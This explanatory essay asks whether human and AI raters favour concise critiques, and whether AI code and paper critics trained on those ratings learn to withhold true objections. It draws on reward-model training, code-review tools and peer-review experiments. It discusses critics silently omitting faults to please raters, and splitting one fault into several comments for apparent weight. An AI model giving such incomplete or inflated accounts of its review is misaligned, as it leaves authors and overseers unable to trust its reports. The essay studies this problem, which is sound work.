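# When raters reward concise criticism over thorough criticism

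## What critics, raters and omissions are

A critique is a set of objections to a piece of work, such as a code change, a research paper or an essay. The critic who writes it can be a person or an AI model. The rater is whoever judges it, whether by scoring it, choosing it over another critique, clicking a thumbs-up or just acting on it. Raters often prefer a short critique to an exhaustive one, though some experiments find the reverse. AI companies train and tune their critics on these judgments, so an AI critic may learn to leave out objections that are true but tedious.

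Take a small code change. A developer adds a Python function that should open files inside one directory, `/safedir`, and refuse every other path. The code adapts an example from OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024):

```python
import os

def get_file_object(path):
    # Define the safe directory
    safe_dir = "/safedir"
    real_path = os.path.realpath(path)
    if not real_path.startswith(safe_dir):
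        raise PermissionError("Access outside /safedir is not allowed.")
    file_obj = open(real_path, "r")
    return file_obj
```

The check has a serious bug because it only compares text. The path `/safedir_private/salaries.txt` also begins with `/safedir`, so the function opens a file from a directory it should protect. Suppose one reviewer posts a single comment that explains this and proposes a fix, and another posts the same comment and six more. The second reviewer notes that the function has no docstring (a line of text describing what it does) and no type annotations, that the comment above `safe_dir` repeats the line below it, and that the error message contains the directory's name instead of reusing the variable. The reviewer also suggests removing `"r"`, which is Python's default, and `file_obj`, since the function could return the opened file directly. All six objections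 are correct, but acting on them would not change what the program does.

A busy author would plausibly rate the single comment higher, because it takes a minute to read and leads straight to a fix. The longer critique contains everything in the shorter one, so it should leave the code better if the author reads all seven comments with equal care. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that comments on trivial points of style distract from critical flaws, and an author who skims may well add the docstring and miss the hole in the access check.

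### Who judges a critique

In code review, another engineer reads a change before it joins the shared code. *Software Engineering at Google* describes how this works at Google. The author uploads the change, reviewers comment on particular lines, and the author revises and replies. This repeats until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". The author must still resolve every comment before committing the change, so even a minor comment makes work for the author. Many teams call the proposed change a pull request and its acceptance a merge.

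AI critics now routinely take part in this process. Anthropic runs its own on nearly every internal pull request, and its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Humans still decide whether to approve. The main rater is the pull request's author, who wants to merge and often gives a verdict by editing the code. Developers of AI reviewers therefore track the share of a reviewer's comments that the author acts on before the merge, called the resolution rate or address rate.

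Peer review of research papers has more raters, who want different things. At NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, reviewers describe a paper's strengths and weaknesses and score it, and the authors respond. An area chair who oversees the paper evaluates the quality of the reviews and recommends a decision. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for language technology conferences, also lets authors report faulty reviews, and area chairs judge those reports.

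Official reviewing norms discourage terseness. Reviewers who submit extremely terse reviews to ACL Rolling Review may lose the right to submit papers in the next cycle, and FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, asks for reviews "as detailed and informative as possible". Some guidance also favors concision. NeurIPS suggests asking the authors three to five questions, on points that could change the reviewer's opinion. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers to list extra experiments that would merely be nice to have as suggestions rather than reasons to reject, so minor objections stay in the review but carry less weight.

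In editing, the critic often repairs the fault as well as naming it. Goforth's *Making edits during production* describes how a copy editor marks changes in the manuscript and leaves queries for the author to resolve. Sometimes the editor has to satisfy someone other than the author. Under the *Code of Practice* of CIEP, a British professional body for editors, the publisher agrees with the author how deeply the editor should intervene, and may keep the editor from dealing with the author at all. Editors also leave things alone for reasons unrelated to anyone's taste. An open textbook from BCcampus notes that deadlines and budgets often force them to put some tasks ahead of others.

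### Two meanings of "concise"

People who ask for concise criticism may want brevity, which means few words for each objection, or selectivity, which means few objections out of all the true ones a critic could make. The reviewer with seven comments on the file function could cut each to five words and be brief but not selective. The reviewer with one comment is selective even if that comment runs to 300 words and describes how an attacker would exploit the bug.

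Only selectivity removes objections, so evidence about brevity does little to show whether a critic will learn to withhold them. Studies often vary or measure only one of the two and describe the result as a finding about length or concision in general. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023), for instance, padded ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 by repeating summaries, headings and the reviewed paper's abstract. The padding was meant to add no useful content, so the trial tests whether raters prefer more words, not whether they prefer more objections. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026), which uses an AI model to grade code review comments, also treats conciseness as brevity, defining it as the fewest words necessary for a single comment to remain fully informative.

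Selectivity is easier to see in the settings of commercial tools. The documentation for Anthropic's *Code Review* suggests that a team might cap minor comments at five per review and have the tool give only the number of remaining comments in its summary. Readers then know that some comments were left out, which they wouldn't know if the critic dropped them silently.

### Serious, minor and false objections

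An objection can be true and serious, true and minor, or false. The prefix bug above is serious and the missing docstring is minor. A false objection, or false alarm, is a report of a fault that does not exist. In one example from *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT complained that two new log messages would duplicate each other, but they were in opposite branches of the same condition, so the program could print only one of them. The study assessed 269 ChatGPT comments that matched nothing in the human reviews. It judged 115 of them meaningful and 68 not meaningful. The other 86 were generic remarks, such as requests to double-check the change, which hardly count as objections.

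The line between serious and minor problems is harder to draw because it depends on the reader and the setting. A nitpick is a true objection that the reader considers too minor to raise. Google's *How to write code review comments* has reviewers label points "Nit" when the author should technically fix them but they won't matter much, while OpenAI describes nitpicks as small complaints that are unhelpful, which implies that the critic shouldn't raise them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook. Pointing it out is correct but may do more harm than good, whereas the same typo in a public manual would probably be worth mentioning.

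A critic's precision is the share of its objections that are correct, and its recall is the share of the real faults that it names. Suppose a larger code change contains ten real faults, two serious and eight minor. A critic drafts twelve objections and posts them all, while a more selective version drafts the same twelve but posts only three. In both cases the author fixes the two serious faults and one minor one.

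| | Posts everything | Posts three |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults named | 2 | 2 |
| Minor faults named | 7 | 1 |
| False alarms | 3 | 0 |
| Precision | 9 of 12 (75%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Recall | 9 of 10 (90%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Objections the author acts on | 3 of 12 (25%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |

The selective version looks much better on precision and perfect on the author's behaviour, but it omits seven real faults. How bad that is depends on how much the minor faults matter. DoorDash, a delivery company that published a benchmark for code reviewers in 2026, gives a critical fault eight times the weight of a low-severity one. With those weights, the selective version's recall rises from 30% to 71%, compared with 96% for the version that posts everything.

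Some developers define precision by usefulness instead of correctness, so what they call precision (the fourth row of the table) is the measure in the last row. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) computes its review bot's precision as the portion of suggestions that authors incorporate. By that definition, a true objection that the author ignores lowers the critic's precision as much as a false alarm does.

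Measuring recall requires a list of the real faults, which nobody has for ordinary work. Researchers often get round this by deliberately inserting faults, called seeded faults, and checking whether a critic finds them.

An omission is a true objection missing from a critique. The selective version has seven, six that it drafted but withheld and one that it missed. A reader who sees only the three posted comments cannot tell these cases apart, but their remedies differ. A critic that misses faults needs more skill, while one that withholds them may only need different instructions. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, faced this ambiguity when critical findings fell from 35 to 29 in its test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Its working explanation was that the model could find the serious bugs but took conservative instructions, such as one to report only high-severity issues, too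 literally.

### How ratings shape an AI critic

Preference training, one of two ways that ratings affect an AI critic, trains a model to produce outputs that raters, or a model of raters, score highly. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) followed the usual steps of preference training to build CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticises code.

1. The critic writes several different critiques of the same piece of work.
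2. Human raters compare the critiques and score them.
3. The developers fit a reward model, a second model that reads a critique and predicts the score raters would give it.
4. The critic writes many new critiques, the reward model scores each one, and a training algorithm adjusts the critic so that high-scoring critiques become more likely.

The reward model stands in for people because the last step needs far more ratings than people could supply. Developers commonly fit it to pairwise choices. If it assigns critique A the score *r*(A) and critique B the score *r*(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

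$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

and fitting means adjusting the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If raters chose the single comment on the file function over the seven comments in 70 of 100 comparisons, the single comment would end up about 0.85 points ahead. A reward model that saw the same pattern across thousands of critiques would learn that dropping minor objections pays, and the critic would then learn it from the reward model.

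None of these four steps requires anyone to check the work for faults that the critique left out. An omission counts against the critic only if the raters notice it and mind, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that raters may struggle to spot important issues that a critique misses. Their rating form included a question about omissions, but only of "clear and severe" problems. The other questions covered whether the critique contained a nitpick, whether it contained a fake problem, how concise it was, and how good it was overall. On such a form, a critique can be marked down for including a minor objection but not for leaving one out.

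Developers can also reward a critic without asking anyone to rate critiques. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) has a model revise its answer using each critique, and rewards the critic based on the quality of the revised answers. A dull but true objection can then raise the critic's reward by improving the revision.

The other route starts after release, when a product adjusts its comments to users' reactions. Every comment from Anthropic's code reviewer has a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. Anthropic asks users to click thumbs-down if a finding was "wrong or noisy", and it uses the counts to tune the reviewer. A thumbs-down can therefore mean that the finding was false, or that it was true but the code's author found it tiresome. Teams do something similar by hand. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25%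 of developers reported adding human feedback from past reviews to the AI reviewer's instructions or context. A product can also use past reactions to build a filter that blocks draft comments similar to ones users disliked. The underlying model may then detect as many problems as before, but the filter keeps some of them from the reader.

Users' reactions provide even less information about omissions than paid raters' scores do, because users can't react to a comment that the product never posted. DoorDash makes this point about acceptance rates. An accepted comment counts as a correct objection and a rejected one as a false alarm, but the bugs that the reviewer missed aren't recorded.

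Whether selective critics are a problem depends on three questions. The first is what raters reward when brevity is separated from selectivity and the minor objections are known to be true. The second is whether AI critics that learn from those ratings come to omit true objections or mostly raise fewer false alarms. The third is how anyone could tell that a critic is withholding objections, since its criticism reads the same whether it noticed a fault and left it out or never noticed it.

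## Why a rater might mark down a true objection

The simplest reason to mark down a true objection is that dealing with it takes more time than it saves. Trębacz and colleagues express this as a formula in their account of the code reviewer that OpenAI trained for Codex, its coding agent. They want the reviewer to favor comments whose expected benefit exceeds their expected cost. If *p* is the chance that a comment is correct, its worth is

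$$pS - K - (1-p)F$$

Here *S* is the harm the author avoids by learning about the fault. *K* is the effort the author spends checking the comment, whether it is right or wrong. *F* is the further harm a false alarm does, for instance when the author changes code that already worked.

A comment's value can be measured in minutes of the author's time. Suppose a comment has a 90% chance of being correct, takes 3 minutes to check, and would waste another 4 minutes if it were wrong. If the fault would have taken up 5 minutes of the author's time later, the comment is worth 0.9 × 5 − 3 − 0.1 × 4 = +1.1 minutes. If the fault would have taken up only 3 minutes, the comment is worth −0.7. The break-even point is a fault that would take up about 3.8 minutes. Even a comment that is certain to be right loses a minute if it takes 3 minutes to check and the fault would have wasted only 2. Leaving out such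 an objection saves the author time, so a rater who marks it down has not made a mistake.

The answer depends on how well the developer knows the inputs, and the chance of a false alarm is easy to overestimate. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six models reviewed programs that benchmarks had labeled correct or buggy. Some programs labeled correct had real defects, so some "false alarms" were true objections. For a team that reviews 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, the study estimates that asking for an explanation and a fix adds 4.9 false alarms by the benchmarks' audited labels, but only 2.0 by adjudicated ones. In the example above, raising the chance of being correct from 90% to 95% lowers the break-even point from 3.8 minutes to 3.4, so a developer who trusts bad labels will hold back some comments that were worth posting.

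The formula also assigns each comment a separate value, although the reader has to divide their attention among them. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers worked with reviews written by a language model. The reviews redirected the developers' attention, and the developers found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. They also saved no time and felt no more confident. This suggests that an author gains less from a long list of comments than the sum of its items implies, though it doesn't prove that minor comments made anyone miss a serious fault.

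### Rare serious faults among tedious comments

The formula needs a value for each fault, but often nobody knows that value when the comment appears. For example, 100 comments that look alike might each point out, correctly, that a function ignores an error another function might return. In 95 cases the error hardly ever happens, and the comment saves 0.2 minutes on average. In the other 5, the ignored error would eventually corrupt some data, and the comment saves 40 minutes. Each comment takes a minute to read.

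Reading all 100 comments takes the author 100 minutes and saves 219 (95 × 0.2 + 5 × 40), a net gain of 119 minutes. But 95 of the comments each take a minute to read and save only 12 seconds, so a thumbs-down is fair for each of them. If a developer sees the 5% approval rate and drops the whole class of comments, the author loses the 119 minutes.

The mistake comes from counting all votes equally, when a thumbs-down represents a loss of 0.8 minutes and a thumbs-up represents a gain of 39. With these numbers, the class of comments is worth posting if slightly more than 2 in 100 concern a serious case, so a useful class could have an approval rate of 3%. A reward model trained on pairwise choices has a similar weakness, because it learns how often raters prefer one critique to another, which is a poor guide to how much was at stake each time.

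A critic that could pick out the 5 serious cases would gain 195 minutes by posting only those, compared with 119 by posting everything. The loss arises when the critic can't tell the cases apart, or when the ratings give it no reason to learn how.

### When someone else benefits

A comment can also be worth posting overall and still be a nuisance to the person who rates it. Suppose a reviewer asks for a docstring that takes the author 2 minutes to write and saves a minute for each of ten developers who use the function later. The team saves a net 8 minutes, but the author rates the comment at the time of the merge, before anyone has saved any time, and some of the developers who will benefit may not have joined the team yet.

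*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* predicts that code review would take longer if teams added ChatGPT as a second reviewer, because the human reviewers would have to check many additional comments. Better code and perhaps cheaper maintenance would likely make up for the extra time later, but the study did not follow the code into maintenance to test this.

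Trębacz and colleagues distinguish two jobs for an automated code checker. One that grades code while a company trains a code-writing model should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises false alarms, whereas one that writes reviews for people should put avoiding false alarms first. They warn that using a single checker for both jobs risks failure in both. The difference follows from their formula, because no person spends three minutes verifying each objection during training. If a critic learned from developers' reactions to drop tedious objections, and a company then used it to grade its models' code, the critic would still drop them even though this no longer saved anyone time.

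### False alarms are visible and omissions are not

Raters can also spot a critique's false alarms more easily than its omissions. A false alarm is written in the critique, where the rater can check it, but the rater can notice an omission only by finding the fault independently, which is what the critic was supposed to do.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested how well language models review answer keys, the lists of answers that a grader should accept. They planted errors by adding wrong answers to keys and removing right ones. The models detected the additions 6 to 7 times as often as the omissions. After subtracting false alarms on faultless keys, detection was 0.30 for additions and 0.09 for omissions, and the figure for omissions was not clearly above zero. Chen and colleagues point out that a review process that only removes answers will push a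 key further toward omission. Ratings that penalize bad comments but not missing ones should likewise push a critic toward leaving out valid comments.

A study of medical notes found a similar result. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took consultation transcripts with accurate notes and made flawed copies of the notes by removing, adding or altering a fact. They measured how often an AI judge scored the flawed copy below the accurate one, where guessing would give 0.50. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for additions and alterations, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Asking the judge whether anything important was missing hardly helped. Detection improved when the system first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but it still flagged only about a quarter of the notes with omissions.

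Both experiments mostly ran the models without extended reasoning, and Chen and colleagues found that reasoning closed the gap on tasks with a simple rule to apply. The experiments' results therefore apply best to fast, high-volume grading, which is also what a reward model does.

It is less certain that people share this blindness. Fox and colleagues, who ran no human comparison themselves, cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as plain errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. An older experiment points the other way. In Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978), people saw diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start, with a branch for "all other problems", and some people's diagrams were missing several main branches. Anyone who noticed the gaps should have assigned many more failures to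 "all other problems", but people, including experienced garage mechanics, were quite insensitive to what was missing. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject corrected for the gaps better, but still not completely.

Judging a critique of code seems closer to the car problem than to the patient messages. A physician can check a short message against the patient's question, but a rater who reads a list of three bugs can notice a missing fourth only by thinking of it. Expertise should help, but relying on it is a problem for companies that want critics to find faults their raters would miss.

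### One critique or two

A second critique can help a rater notice what the first one left out. If a review of the file function from the previous section mentions only the missing docstring, it may look adequate by itself, but it looks negligent next to a review that explains how `/safedir_private` gets past the check.

Reactions to single comments provide no such contrast, because the user only decides whether this comment was better than silence. Side-by-side ranking does provide it, so long as one of the critiques names the fault. In the procedure that McAleese and colleagues followed, the same critic writes several critiques of each piece of work. If each draft independently names a particular fault with probability *q*, the chance that two drafts differ on it is

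$$2q(1-q)$$

When the critic names the fault in half its drafts, the rater can see in half of all pairs what one draft left out. When it names the fault in 10% of drafts, this share falls to 18% of pairs, and at 2% of drafts it is about 4%. A critic that has nearly stopped raising some kind of objection will therefore seldom produce the comparison that could correct it. Adding critiques by people or other models would restore the contrast.

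The rater still has to notice the contrast, and an AI rater may not. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave language models an original document and a copy with parts deleted, and asked them to list the deletions. The models of the time did poorly even though they had both texts. Spotting omissions should be harder in rubric-based grading and code review, where the missing item is an idea instead of a line of text.

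### Do minor points weaken a serious one?

Raters might also dislike long critiques even when they have enough time and information, because people may judge a set of items by something like its average instead of its total. Suppose the serious comment on the file function has a severity of 9 out of 10 and each of the six minor ones has a 2. The long critique has the higher total, 21 to 9, but its average is only 3, compared with 9 for the short one. A rater who averages would therefore think less of the critique with each true but minor point it adds.

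*The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) found this pattern in several experiments in which each judge saw only one version of an offer or penalty.

| What people judged | Main item alone | With a minor item added |
|---|---|---|
| Price they would pay for an iPod with a cover; extra: one free song | $242 | $177 |
| Price per night for a hotel with a five-star pool; extra: a three-star restaurant | $109 | $92 |
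| Severity (1–7) of a $750 littering fine; extra: two hours of community service | 5.83 | 5.22 |

People who had to choose what to include didn't expect a minor addition to weaken the whole. Of 29 government employees, 25 recommended a fine with community service over the fine alone, but students who judged the penalties found the combination milder. When Weaver and colleagues told judges to form a general impression of a scholarship, their ratings looked like averages of its components, but when they told judges to memorize the components, the ratings looked more like sums. Raters may therefore mark down minor objections more when a form asks for one overall score than when it takes them through the comments one by one.

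Drug advertisements are a closer match for criticism, because a list of side effects makes true statements about a product's faults. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements*, ran six experiments with 3,059 Americans. In one, 804 people heard a real 78-second commercial for an antidepressant, either complete or with three seconds about minor side effects cut out. Those who heard the complete version rated the side effects as less severe overall. They also remembered more of the major side effects (3.18 against 2.78), so they hadn't stopped listening. Across the pooled studies, the minor items lowered perceived severity by 0.285 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. The effect disappeared when the researchers printed the major side effects in large, bold red type.

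The participants in that study rated the drug, though, not the quality of the warning. If the result carries over to code review, an author who reads seven comments will think the code is in better shape than an author who reads only the serious one. That could do more harm than a low score for the critic. The result also suggests that critics could remedy this by making the serious objections stand out, without removing any of the others.

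Other attempts to find the effect have had mixed results. The idea that weak information reduces the influence of strong information goes back to Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981), who found that irrelevant details about a person made people's predictions less extreme. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* by asking 796 participants to predict students' grades. Some saw only relevant facts, while others also saw irrelevant ones, such as that the student considered himself cheerful. The irrelevant facts made no difference to their predictions.

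The iPod result is fragile too. It came from 54 people, 12 of whom played the seller. *Does the Presenter's Paradox Actually Work in Digital Marketing?*, by the marketing research firm Speero, repeated the test with 596 people and found a gap of $11 instead of $65, which could easily be due to chance. In another Speero test, a spare battery raised the price people put on a camera by about $50. These commercial tests deserve less weight than the preregistered replication, but their results are consistent with it.

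Even when dilution occurs, averaging may not be the cause. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of it to people's ordinary assumption that others mention things because they matter. A reader who assumes this of a critic might take six remarks on style to mean that style is the main problem. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that irrelevant details in the 1981 experiments made the person described seem less typical of the category people were using to predict behavior. Details more typical of the category could cancel or reverse the effect. If so, a minor objection that fits the serious one, such as a second careless path check, might make the serious one more convincing.

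It also matters whether people see the options together or separately. In the experiments by Weaver and colleagues, those who chose what to include saw both versions, while the judges saw one. Krüger, Mata and Ihmels (2014), in *The Presenter's Paradox Revisited*, varied the role and the format separately. In either role, people who saw both versions preferred the larger bundle, and people who saw only one were largely indifferent. A SIPS conference talk, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), reports a replication of related experiments by Hsee (1998). People who judged options separately again favored the one that offered less, by 0.32 to 0.99 standard deviations, but there was weaker evidence that people who see both favor the one that offers more. If critiques work the same way, a long critique should do better in a side-by-side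 ranking than in ratings of one critique at a time. Critiques may differ, however, because six extra comments take effort to accept, unlike a free song.

### Length as a sign of effort

Raters may also reward a long critique because its writer seems to have tried hard, especially if they lack the time or knowledge to check it. An experiment by Petty and Cacioppo (1984) shows how this could happen. Students read either three strong arguments or nine weak ones for a new university exam. Those who might have to take it the next year found the three strong ones more persuasive. Those told it was ten years away were more persuaded by the nine weak ones, apparently because they took the number of arguments as evidence for the conclusion.

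True but weak arguments may work similarly. Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *"Top 10" reasons*, showed people either ten reasons to do something or only the strongest few. Among 34 smokers, those shown two reasons to quit were more inclined to quit than those shown ten (5.36 against 3.90 on a seven-point scale). With reasons to exercise, the short list did better only among students who enjoy thinking hard. The long list did slightly better among the others, though that difference could be chance. In Speero's larger test of the smoking list, readers of three reasons rated the consequences of smoking as more serious, while readers of ten rated smoking as riskier.

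*Fault Trees* reports that people considered a cause of car trouble more important when a diagram divided it into two branches. A critic could exploit this by splitting one fault into several comments, which would add length and apparent weight without adding objections.

These studies suggest that the kind of rater matters. Someone who is paid to score critiques all day and has no stake in the code might reward length, while an author who has to answer each comment would resent it. The padded-review trial by Goldberg and colleagues directly tests whether raters favor longer reviews.

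### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation makes different predictions about how editing a critique changes its score. The table covers the case where the rater sees one critique at a time and all the objections are true.

| Change to the critique | If raters count time | If raters average | If raters take length for effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a minor objection to a serious one | Falls | Falls | Rises |
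| Add a second, equally serious objection | Rises | Stays the same | Rises |
| Add a minor objection to a list of minor ones | Falls | Stays the same | Rises |
| Use fewer words for the same objections | Rises | Stays the same | Falls |

The experiment in the first row is the one people are most likely to run, but only those in the second and third rows can distinguish impatience from averaging. Another test is to print the serious objection in bold. This should remove most of the penalty for minor objections if raters average, but it should help much less if the author still has to deal with every comment before merging.

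Giving raters proof that the minor objections are true would help separate the parts of OpenAI's formula. Raters would no longer have to check each objection or risk a false alarm, but they would still have to spend time reading and fixing it. If they then stop minding the extra comments, they had disliked them mostly out of distrust, and a more accurate critic could raise more objections without losing points. If they still mind, greater accuracy won't help, and training on their ratings will keep pushing the critic to leave out true objections.

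To test whether raters miss what a short critique leaves out, researchers could ask them to score one, tell them about a serious fault it omitted, and ask for a new score. A large drop would mean that the raters had rewarded the omission only because they didn't know about it. Researchers could also show the same minor objections to the developers who maintain the code a year later. If those developers value the objections and the original author didn't, they disagree because the developers are the ones who have to deal with the problems.

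## Controlled experiments on how readers rate peer reviews

Conferences and journals keep thousands of reviews and can ask their own reviewers, editors and authors to rate them, so peer review supplies much of the experimental evidence on how people judge criticism. The padded-review trial by Goldberg and colleagues tests the effect of length most directly. It reverses the comparison in the last row of the table above by showing some raters the same objections in more words. Scores should fall if raters count reading time against a review, stay the same if they average its objections, and rise if they treat length as a sign of effort.

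### Padded reviews at NeurIPS 2022

The trial used ten papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2022 and one randomly chosen review of each. The 458 raters had reviewed or overseen other papers at the conference and worked in related areas. None of them had seen the original reviews. Each rater received one paper and either the original review or a padded copy, chosen at random. Nobody told the raters that the experiment was about length.

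Goldberg and colleagues padded the reviews by repeating summaries, headings and abstracts, writing out the answers to the form's multiple-choice questions, and adding wordy lead-ins. In one review, a weakness introduced with just "Training efficiency" became "The second con in my opinion is regarding the training efficiency". Both versions of that review list the same three weaknesses and two questions. The padding nearly tripled the average length, to 755 words.

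Raters scored each review's quality from 1 to 7, where 3 meant "fair", 4 "good" and 5 "very good". The originals averaged 3.73 and the padded copies 4.29, a gain of 0.56 points. Goldberg and colleagues also report a statistic that compares scores in pairs:

$$\tau = P(L > S) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(L = S)$$

*L* is a randomly chosen rater's score for the long version of a review, and *S* is another rater's score for the short version of the same review. τ is the probability that *L* is higher than *S*, with ties counted as half. For example, if three raters give the short version 3, 4 and 4, and three others give the long version 4, 4 and 5, the long version scores higher in five of the nine pairs and ties in four, so τ is (5 + 2)/9, or 0.78. If padding made no difference, τ would be 0.5. In the trial it was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.69. No rater saw both versions, so τ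 is not the share of people who prefer longer reviews.

Raters also said how far they agreed with four statements about the review, on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. Padding raised all four scores.

| What raters scored | Average gain from padding | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 7) | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Covers all the required aspects (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Gives constructive feedback (−2 to 2) | 0.37 | 0.60 |
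| Supports its evaluations well (−2 to 2) | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Shows an adequate understanding of the paper (−2 to 2) | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The gain on coverage was the largest, even though the padded copies covered nothing new. The padding method may explain part of it. Raters had to check whether the review commented on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and writing out a review's multiple-choice answers adds a sentence that mentions each of these. Still, the raters had the paper and were asked directly about completeness. A critic trained on such ratings could learn to make up for a missing objection with filler.

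These results fit the idea that raters treat length as a sign of effort, and they are evidence against the idea that raters are impatient with long reviews, at least for these raters. But the raters were volunteers who knew they were taking part in research, and they didn't have to act on the criticism. An author who must answer every point might have less patience with a 755-word review. The effect was smaller among the 124 raters who had overseen papers (0.39 points) than among the 334 who had reviewed them (0.58), though the difference could be due to chance.

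Since the padding added words but no objections, the result doesn't contradict the claim that people dislike exhaustive criticism. A rater could like a long review that describes three weaknesses and still dislike one that lists nine. Testing that claim would require reviews of equal length that contain different numbers of true objections.

Researchers can measure a review's length separately from the number of points it makes. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to break each review into self-contained points. It counts these points as well as characters because padding can inflate a review's length. The count includes points from the summary and about the reviewed paper's strengths, so anyone studying selectivity would need to count only the weaknesses.

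### Authors' ratings and disagreement between raters

Apart from the trial, Goldberg and colleagues collected ratings of unaltered reviews from authors, fellow reviewers, meta-reviewers (who oversee several papers) and outsiders. The whole project had 7,740 participants. Authors gave much higher ratings to reviews that recommended accepting their papers. Favorable reviews might simply be better written, so the researchers looked for pairs of reviews that the same author had rated on the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. They used only pairs in which the longer review was at most one and a half times the length of the shorter, and in which people other than the authors had rated the two within a point of each other.

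In the 418 pairs that qualified, authors scored the unfavorable review 1.41 points lower on average, and τ was 0.82. The gap is two and a half times the effect of padding. It is also larger than the one-point difference that the matching allowed, so differences in quality, as judged by others, can't easily explain the whole gap. Authors rated unfavorable reviews lower on every criterion, including whether the reviewer had understood the paper. They had nothing to gain by this, because their ratings affected neither the reviewers nor the decision on the paper. The other groups' ratings showed no strong trend in either direction.

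This matters for AI code reviewers because their main rater is the code's author. However, Goldberg and colleagues compared verdicts, not numbers of objections. If authors rate a review lower for each fault it finds, the bias should carry over to code review, and a critic trained on authors' ratings will learn to find fewer faults. If authors are only reacting to the word "reject", the bias may have little effect on how they rate a comment on a single line of code.

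*The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) proposes a remedy for both biases. Conferences would release reviews in two stages, which should discourage authors from retaliating against harsh reviewers, and would limit the length of the part released first. A word limit would reduce padding, but a reviewer who runs out of room will presumably also cut minor objections that are true. *WarrantScore* (2026) instead tests automatic measures of review quality on original and padded reviews to find ones that score both alike.

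Raters also disagreed with each other. Goldberg and colleagues examined every case in which two people had scored the same two reviews. Excluding ties, the two raters ranked the reviews in opposite orders 28% to 32% of the time, depending on the criterion. Reviewers who score papers disagree at a similar rate. Random scoring would produce opposite orders 50% of the time.

A simple model gives a sense of how noisy this is as training data. Assume that one review in each pair is really better, and that each rater independently picks it with probability *p*. Two raters then disagree with probability

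$$2p(1-p)$$

which equals 30% when *p* is about 0.82. About one label in five would then be wrong. Taking the majority of three raters would bring the share of correct labels to about 91%, so a developer can buy a cleaner signal by collecting more ratings.

Collecting more ratings does not reduce a bias that raters share. If most people prefer the padded version, they will agree, and the model will count their agreement as accuracy. A reward model trained on a larger set of these ratings would learn the preference for padding more reliably.

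Some of the noise comes from differences between harsh and lenient raters. Goldberg and colleagues modeled each score as the sum of the review's quality, the rater's general severity and a remainder specific to that rating. They estimated that quality accounts for only about a third of the variation in outside raters' scores, and slightly less for authors, whose severity varies more. Asking one person to compare two critiques removes the differences in severity, which is a good reason to train on comparisons, but it doesn't remove the remainder, which is the largest of the three parts.

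### Manuscripts with planted flaws

Reviewers get credit for padding their reviews, even though padding adds no substance. Medical journals have studied whether reviewers also get credit for finding real faults. Researchers insert faults into a manuscript, send it to reviewers, and compare the number of faults each reviewer reports with editors' opinions of that reviewer's work.

Callaham, Baxt and colleagues (1998) studied 4,161 reviews by 395 reviewers, which one journal's editors rated from 1 to 5 over three and a half years. Of these reviewers, 124 also reviewed a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the number of flaws they reported, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many as poorly rated ones. Editors' ratings therefore reflect some ability to find flaws, but a correlation of 0.53 means the two measures share only about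 28% of their variation.

The correlation also compares reviewers rather than individual reviews. A careful reviewer probably finds more flaws, explains them better and writes more, so we can't tell which of these the editors were rewarding. According to *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007), editors at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* combine six aspects of a review into one overall score, and the journal stops using reviewers who regularly score 1 or 2. Over time, this selects for whatever editors like, much as preference training does.

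A randomized trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, comes closer to showing cause and effect. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) sent about 600 reviewers up to three papers over several months. The researchers had inserted nine major and five minor errors into each paper. After the first paper, one group attended a day of training, another received a self-study package, and a third got neither. Two editors rated each review with a standard questionnaire, and two researchers counted the major errors the reviewer had reported.

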